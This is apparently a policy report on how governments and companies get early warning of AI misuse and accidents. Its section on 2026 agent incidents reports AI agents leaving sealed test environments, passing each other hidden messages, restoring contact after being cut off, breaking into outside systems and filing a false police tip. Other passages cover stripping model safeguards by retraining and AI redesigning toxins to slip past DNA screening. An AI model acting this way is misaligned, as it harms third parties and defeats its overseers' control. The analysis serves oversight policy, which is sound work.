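A ban applies only at the company that imposes it. Someone Anthropic bans can try Grok the next day, and xAI won't know about the first attempt unless someone warns it. This is the best argument for telling other providers and the government early. In the espionage case, Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers it had agreements with.

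The objection is that the system has to scan everyone's conversations to catch a few dangerous people. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and may stop if they think an official could read the answers. Pathogen researchers might switch to open-weight models that they can run privately, and so might the people the filters are meant to catch.

Many politicians also distrust the agencies that would receive the reports. In a statement for the December hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, warned that AI-assisted reviews of social media by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, could chill free speech. Paul, a Republican, objects to the 2015 law over FBI pressure on Twitter and Facebook.

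How much privacy users lose for an early warning depends on what the provider passes on, and when. In the invented example, sending every flagged conversation to the FBI would expose about 100,000 innocent conversations a day and make the 10 dangerous ones hard to find. If a second filter and then human reviewers each cleared 99% of the harmless conversations they checked, the FBI would receive about 10 harmless conversations and 9 dangerous ones. Agents could look into 19 cases a day, and a judge could reasonably take them seriously.

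That review might take a day or more. The delay matters little when someone is slowly learning to grow a pathogen, but a great deal when a hacker can empty a database in six hours. Other defenders first need technical information, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, which providers can share without disclosing anyone's conversations. A provider could therefore send technical indicators within hours and wait for human review before naming a user.

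This would still leave the public relying on the companies' judgement about whom to report. Technology companies already publish counts of the government's demands for user data. AI providers could similarly publish how many users they report on their own initiative and how many of those reports turned out to be mistaken.

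## Detecting misuse of models that anyone can download

A provider can report only the users it can see. When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else sees the questions or answers, so the first outward sign of misuse may be an order for synthetic DNA or a break-in to a hospital's computer network.

### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

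A developer that publishes its weights loses usage logs and the power to ban accounts. It can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. It can ask a platform such as Hugging Face to take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down.

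Some use of the largest open-weight models remains visible because these models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy takes up 320 gigabytes and needs at least two of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Many people instead rent access from a hosting company, which could keep logs and check its customers. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for obligations on such companies. Hosting companies would still miss anyone who runs the model on their own chips.

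Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can publish its altered copy for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Officials can find such copies on public platforms, sometimes before anyone has used them to do harm, but they can't tell from the copies who is using them or for what.

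### How durable the built-in safeguards are

Users can switch off any filters that come with an open-weight model. A trained tendency to refuse is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but many open-weight models rarely refuse. *BioTIER* (2026) measures how often models correctly refuse risky biology requests. The highest-scoring open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, did so 47.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for GLM-5.2 and 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the other hacking and biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

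Retraining and similar tampering can defeat stronger safeguards too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions that other researchers had specially hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. On a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full and specific help), every model's most harmful result was above 0.74. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the exact scores may not apply to frontier models.

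Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more promising approach because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as safeguards added after training did. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

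Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data works better for biology than for hacking, because hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and network defence. But it isn't reliable even for biology. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and a model that never learned a subject can still use a textbook or scientific paper that the user gives it.

### How much notice the lag provides

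Closed models give some notice of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has started to widen again. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May.

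Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones.

An average lag is also a poor predictor of sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large gains in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

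### Testing before and after release

Users can remove a model's refusals, so a developer can learn more about the risk by removing them before testing the model. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines described doing this with its open-weight Inkling models. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the retrained models offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models provided. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Such tests are rare, and the only earlier example among frontier open-weight models that Casper and colleagues knew of was gpt-oss.

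Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models shows how much risk the release adds, but each release loosens the standard for the next. If ten releases in a row were each 5% more capable than the last, each might pass as a small change, but the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

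Developers can also give defenders time to prepare before a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said on August 14 it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai's models had by then found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is a short time to fix that many, since even the firewall flaws in Verizon's 2025 report took a median of 32 days to fix.

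After release, anyone can retest the model as tools improve, without the developer's permission, but no one can recall it. In October, about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, Epoch AI used it to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. This result gives browser makers a reason to deliver fixes faster.

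### NTIA's 2024 plan and what the government built

In 2024 NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. NTIA's *Recommendations* instead proposed a monitoring programme in which officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. For each risk, they would keep a list of early indicators, thresholds and possible responses. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

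By December 2026 the government had built parts of the first step and much less of the other two.

| What NTIA recommended | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as a guide to future open-weight ones | CAISSI does this under voluntary agreements, but its public reports on American models are on hold |
| Decide which models need testing before their weights are released | No public criteria; the White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models |
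| Measure how far open-weight models lag | AISI and Epoch AI publish estimates; CAISSI has compared American and Chinese models |
| Set indicators, thresholds and responses for each risk | No public list; the one known federal threshold is secret and covers only hacking |
| Keep the ability to restrict weights if necessary | In August the administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models, according to Axios |

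The joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, is the clearest example of existing monitoring. Moonshot released the hosted version on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before that date. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

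The assessment concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. Knowing this before the weights come out is useful, but four days is too short for most small companies to improve their defences. NTIA's plan would have required officials to decide in advance how to respond to such a result.

Federal work on other risks has been slower. FedScoop reports that Scale AI and the Commerce Department's testing centre announced the partnership behind DualChem in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark came out.

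NTIA also drew up a sample table for deciding how to respond to a weapons risk, based on who could make a weapon with AI's help and where they could get the materials. Possible responses include restricting the materials as well as the models. In biology, the main example of such a material is synthetic DNA.

### How screening catches a DNA order

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that makes DNA to order, or make it in the lab with a benchtop synthesiser. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus might use the same services, so a careful supplier checks each order in several steps:

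1. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a specialist reviews the order.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it.
4. If the order still looks suspicious, the supplier refuses it and reports it to the FBI.

Reporting an order before the customer receives the DNA gives warning before any harm is done. This works whether the customer's instructions came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a book.

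The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, and in April 2024 the Biden administration made the use of screened suppliers a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that requirement revised or replaced within 90 days, according to Legis1. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late.

Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, which must check their customers and screen orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, the government will phase in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027. NIST must carry out much of the policy without enough dedicated funding.

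Privately funded customers can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The policy also doesn't cover sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or synthesisers already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only in the United States and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may still adopt screening to keep American customers.

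The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would close the gap for private customers. It would require every gene synthesis company that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would use audits and test orders to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have a much better chance, so the targets also include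 keeping that information hard to find.

AI could make the first step less reliable by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. In a 2025 *Science* paper, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) tested screening software with tens of thousands of such designs. After developers updated the software, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers estimated by computer how likely the designs were to work and did not make the proteins, so the danger of the missed designs is uncertain. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can evade screening in a similar way. The paper recommends limiting that ability in all models and strengthening screening.

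### When disease surveillance would notice

If someone gets past screening and releases a pathogen, public health agencies have to find it among ordinary illnesses. A patient has to become ill and see a doctor, who has to order the right test or notice an unusual cluster of cases. The first known Covid-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31. If infections doubled every five days, an outbreak would grow about 18-fold in three weeks (2^(21/5)).

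Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak sooner than clinics can, because infected people may shed a virus before they see a doctor. Routine tests check for known diseases, so finding a new pathogen means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and recognising what doesn't belong. Either method detects the pathogen only after people are infected. Detection can still limit the outbreak by giving hospitals and vaccine makers more time. But scientists may need much longer to establish that someone made the pathogen, and its genome would not reveal which AI model helped.

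Disease surveillance has a clear advantage over monitoring AI models because it also works for natural outbreaks. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness because they, too, help with natural outbreaks.

### What network defenders can see

In a cyberattack, defenders see what the intruder does on their network, such as logging in from an unusual place, scanning for other machines or copying files. Defenders get these warnings after the attack has begun, though sometimes before the intruder has stolen or damaged anything.

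The traces an attack leaves on a victim's systems seldom show which AI model the attacker used, or whether there was one. The model runs outside those systems and writes commands, which the attacker's software sends. A command looks the same whether it came from a person, Claude or a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. An unusually fast attack suggests automation, but hackers used automated tools long before language models existed.

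When malicious software contacts a hosted model from the victim's computer, the connection identifies the provider, which may be able to trace the account. If the attacker instead runs an open-weight model, the software contacts only the attacker's server, and investigators would probably have to get into that server to identify the model.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. But that finding doesn't show which model was involved, because the same agent software can often work with several.

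Defenders can block an intruder without knowing which model the intruder used, but officials need that information to judge whether open-weight releases are causing more attacks. The public record probably overstates the share of attacks that involve hosted models, because their providers can detect and report misuse.

### Whether to limit open releases

The case for open weights includes direct evidence that they help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Organisations can also run open-weight models without sending private data to another company, and often at much lower cost, though low prices benefit attackers too. For hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task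 of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Researchers also need access to the weights. Thinking Machines notes that much of what is known about how easily a model's refusals can be bypassed comes from outside researchers who could study open-weight models directly. It also warns that without strong open-weight models, a few companies could end up with most of the expertise.

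Some opponents of restrictions on open models argue that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's retraining service for less than $0.20. But the provider of a closed model can inspect customers' training data, close their accounts or withdraw the service.

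The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A limit on frontier models would not have prevented this because the image models are small, as NTIA's *Policy Approaches* points out.

The case for limits in hacking and biology rests mainly on test results and the fact that nobody can reverse a release. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt its defenses that quickly. His argument is strongest for model abilities that defenders need months to prepare for.

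American limits would also have little effect on models released abroad, and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. The government could order American platforms not to host them, but people could download them elsewhere, and some lawyers think the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A delay before release is less restrictive for developers than a ban, and Z.ai has already voluntarily accepted a short one. To be useful, a delay would have to give defenders enough time to fix the problems discovered in the early tests, which for many organisations means more than two weeks.

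## How information reaches the government: reports, auditors and staff

The earliest signs of a capability jump, a model-weight theft or a defeated safeguard usually appear inside an AI company, although a hospital or a DNA supplier may notice the effects of misuse. Federal officials depend on legally required reports, outside auditors or employees to learn of those early signs. A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how long the information can take to reach them.

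### Laws that make companies report

The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly schedule for the reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded the order.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Two sets of federal rules, on cyberattacks and on securities, could also cover some AI incidents.

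| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | None since January 20, 2025 |
| California's SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
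| California's SB 53, internal use | The company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | As above |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
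| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Companies were still preparing for the rules in late September |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | The SEC and the public | Four business days after that judgement | In force, but only for listed companies |

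California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, provides poor early warning of theft or misuse. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. Misuse counts once it has caused a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model without anyone having to file an incident report in California.

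The law's remaining category, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The quarterly summaries may be more useful for detecting capability jumps, because they cover models that a company uses internally and may never release. But the company decides what goes into its assessment, and a jump just after one summary might not appear until the next, three months later.

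Shorter deadlines don't solve the problem for a theft. In the hypothetical case at the start, a thief needed 60 hours to copy a model's weights, and the company noticed after 20. If the company then took the full 72 hours the federal cyber law allows, CISA would hear about the theft 32 hours after the thief finished.

That law could still fit better than SB 53, because a serious loss of confidential data can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. It applies to companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and whether a particular AI developer is covered will depend on CISA's definitions.

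The SEC's rule does not cover OpenAI, which is still private and has put off selling shares to the public, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The rule also concerns incidents that matter to a company's own investors, so a model breaking into somebody else's network might not qualify. Securities law can lead to other disclosures, though. In November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

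SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass an incident report to the federal government but doesn't require it to, and the office must first weigh trade secrets and national security. This adds a step to the chain that Wasil and colleagues described in 2024, because a state official must recognise the danger and know which federal agency to call. The office can also accept reports made under a comparable federal rule instead of separate state reports. No such rule exists, but one would send reports directly to the federal government.

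The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026. Enforcement also depends on the state's attorney general. That month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders would have much more trouble noticing a missing confidential report than a missing public document.

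Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check them. But the Carnegie Endowment report says California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

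### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision) broke into several companies' systems during tests. The break-ins were accidental, and the developers disclosed them voluntarily. The dates of the incidents and disclosures are the best public evidence of how quickly news of a dangerous model spreads.

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment on May 26, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the dates from a presentation the company gave in August. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents going online without permission and leaving each other messages on an internal system, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an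 alert about suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the system where the agents had been leaving messages. The on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

On July 4 the agents caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the credentials they had been using, deleted the messages and fixed the software flaw, but four days later the agents had another way to communicate. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

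Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about it, unaware that its own models were responsible. OpenAI identified the break-in on its own systems on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported.

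Willison's timeline doesn't mention anyone notifying a federal agency. On July 23, the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Officials may have heard privately, but they could have learned of the attack by July 16 and its cause by July 21 at the latest, when the companies disclosed them publicly.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest was from April. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations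 on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It published its findings on July 30.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected. Meta said in August that one of its models had also got out of a test.

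The last case was minor, but the victim was a public authority. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

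| Incident | Began | Developer understood it | Victim learned | Federal officials learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | First internet access May 26; break-in in July | July 19–20 | By July 16, through its own monitoring | No date published; public on July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | April, for the earliest | July 24 | July 27, for those it could reach | No date published; public on July 30 |
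| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | After about September 18 | October 7 | White House briefed by October 9 |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company briefed the White House on several cases involving federal, state and local websites, and also notified each agency. Anthropic's July report on the more serious break-ins does not mention notifying the government.

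Most of the delay came before the companies understood what had happened. Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to discover its earliest incident, depending on when in April it began, and then three days to contact the victims. The false tip went unnoticed for at least 62 of the 81 days before the police heard about it. A law that sets a deadline counted from the day a company discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery.

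A law that sets the reporting deadline from the first reasonable suspicion could give the government earlier notice. If OpenAI had been required to report the June 27 alert within 72 hours, officials would have known by June 30, before the agents got into Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to judge the alert serious enough to report, and the people who saw it didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A reporting trigger that leaves less to judgement, such as any unauthorised connection from a sealed test environment to the internet, would avoid this problem, though it would produce many trivial reports.

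The companies had been monitoring their tests less closely than their products, and they run those tests with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the monitoring it uses on released products would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in as unsafe. Anthropic says the same of the safeguards on its public models. OpenAI now plans to extend its monitoring of research systems and put one team in charge of incident response.

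California's new AI safety law, SB 53, had no effect on how quickly news of the Hugging Face break-in came out. The state said the break-in didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours if they clearly raised the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted without a user's request or its weights were stolen. OpenAI's incident would have had a much better chance of qualifying under that bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

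State prosecutors then used their ordinary investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other state prosecutors asked the company to preserve documents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that California's attorney general also issued a subpoena. A subpoena can uncover what a company left out of its public account, but officials must first know what to ask about.

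### The White House Accord

The federal government responded to these incidents with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign.

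Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight inside each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and detection tools work, and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
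3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The internal team matters because on June 27, on-call engineers saw an alert and let the test run. A separate team with the authority to stop the test might have decided differently, if it had seen the alert the same day and didn't answer to the people responsible for the test.

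The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's SI Force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
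| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

None of the dates is a deadline for finishing the audit. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, so an auditor who started on December 31 and took as long would finish in mid-March. A board committee that met by the end of January would review the company's compliance without the completed audit.

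The agreement has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows that Congress or an agency might later turn the measures into law. ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The December statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, set dates for the companies but described no checks by the government.

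A bigger weakness for early warning is that, under the four layers, the internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board. Mascellino's description includes no requirement to tell a federal agency. An auditor who discovered a dangerous capability jump in an internal model could comply fully with the Accord by telling only the board. The description also doesn't mention the theft of weights.

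Under US securities law, a financial auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must report it to the board if management fails to deal with it. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must give the SEC the report within one more business day. A similar rule for AI auditors would need to define what counts as serious, since a dangerous capability usually breaks no law.

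### What an auditor would need to see

An "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's published safety documents to spending months inside its offices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, because a model can cause harm even if no customer has ever used it.

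Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and mostly assesses a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, requires more access and covers risks across the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company. They concede that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

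The access they have in mind includes a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the emergencies that concern federal agencies, an auditor would need roughly these records:

| What the auditor wants to know | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Has an unreleased model made a sudden jump? | Its test results, the computing power behind it, and who inside the company uses it and for what |
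| Could someone have copied the weights? | Access logs, a list of every copy, and the results of staged thefts |
| Are users getting past the safeguards? | Attempts to beat the filters, a sample of flagged accounts, and a count of reports to the authorities |
| Do staff act on alarms? | Alerts, the decisions that followed, and private interviews with the people on call |

The last row would have mattered most in OpenAI's case. Someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the evidence, which was an alert from June and a decision to carry on.

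Timing would have mattered too, because an auditor who visited in April would have left before the agents began to misbehave. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring and an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. The Accord's wording would allow this but doesn't require it.

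Companies reasonably fear losing secrets, so the proposal suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors could also use AI to summarise records that no outsider may read, though they would then have to trust the summary. Companies and auditors could publish a shortened report and give the full version to the board and, "in some cases", to regulators. Early warning would depend on regulators getting the full report, but the Accord gives them no right to it.

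Auditor independence is harder to secure when the company chooses and pays the auditor, because an audit firm that wants next year's contract has a motive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between an AI company and an audit firm. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms.

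Six simultaneous assessments on the scale of METR's would also need about 15 full-time people with rare skills and no ties to the companies. Finding them is possible, but the Accord gave the companies four weeks to hire them. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes AI auditing and so has a stake in the idea, but it acknowledges in its paper that hasty growth could reduce audits to a "checkbox exercise".

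### Employees as sources

Employees can notice things that no report mentions, and they can tell the government the same day. Federal officials could ask for regular interviews, run a hotline, or wait for someone to come forward.

Interviews require the least courage from staff because nobody has to decide that something is alarming enough to report. A team of two or three officials could speak to ten researchers a month at each of five companies, and a change in tone from one month to the next may be informative on its own. In OpenAI's case, a June interview with the right person might have revealed that agents were going online without permission. But only a few people in a large company knew this, and a company that picks the interviewees can easily leave them out.

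In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline, which would let people who know about a problem report it on their own initiative. It would need staff who can tell an ordinary software fault from a dangerous one and who know which official to call at night. It would also attract reports based on personal grievances and misunderstandings. Without it, an alarmed employee in 2026 would have to choose between CAISI, the FBI, the SEC, a member of Congress and a state office, some of which have little idea how to handle a report about an AI model.

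People who use any of these channels risk their jobs and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Federal law protects employees who report certain offences, such as securities fraud. But someone who reports that a model has become dangerous may not be reporting anything illegal, so they may have no protection.

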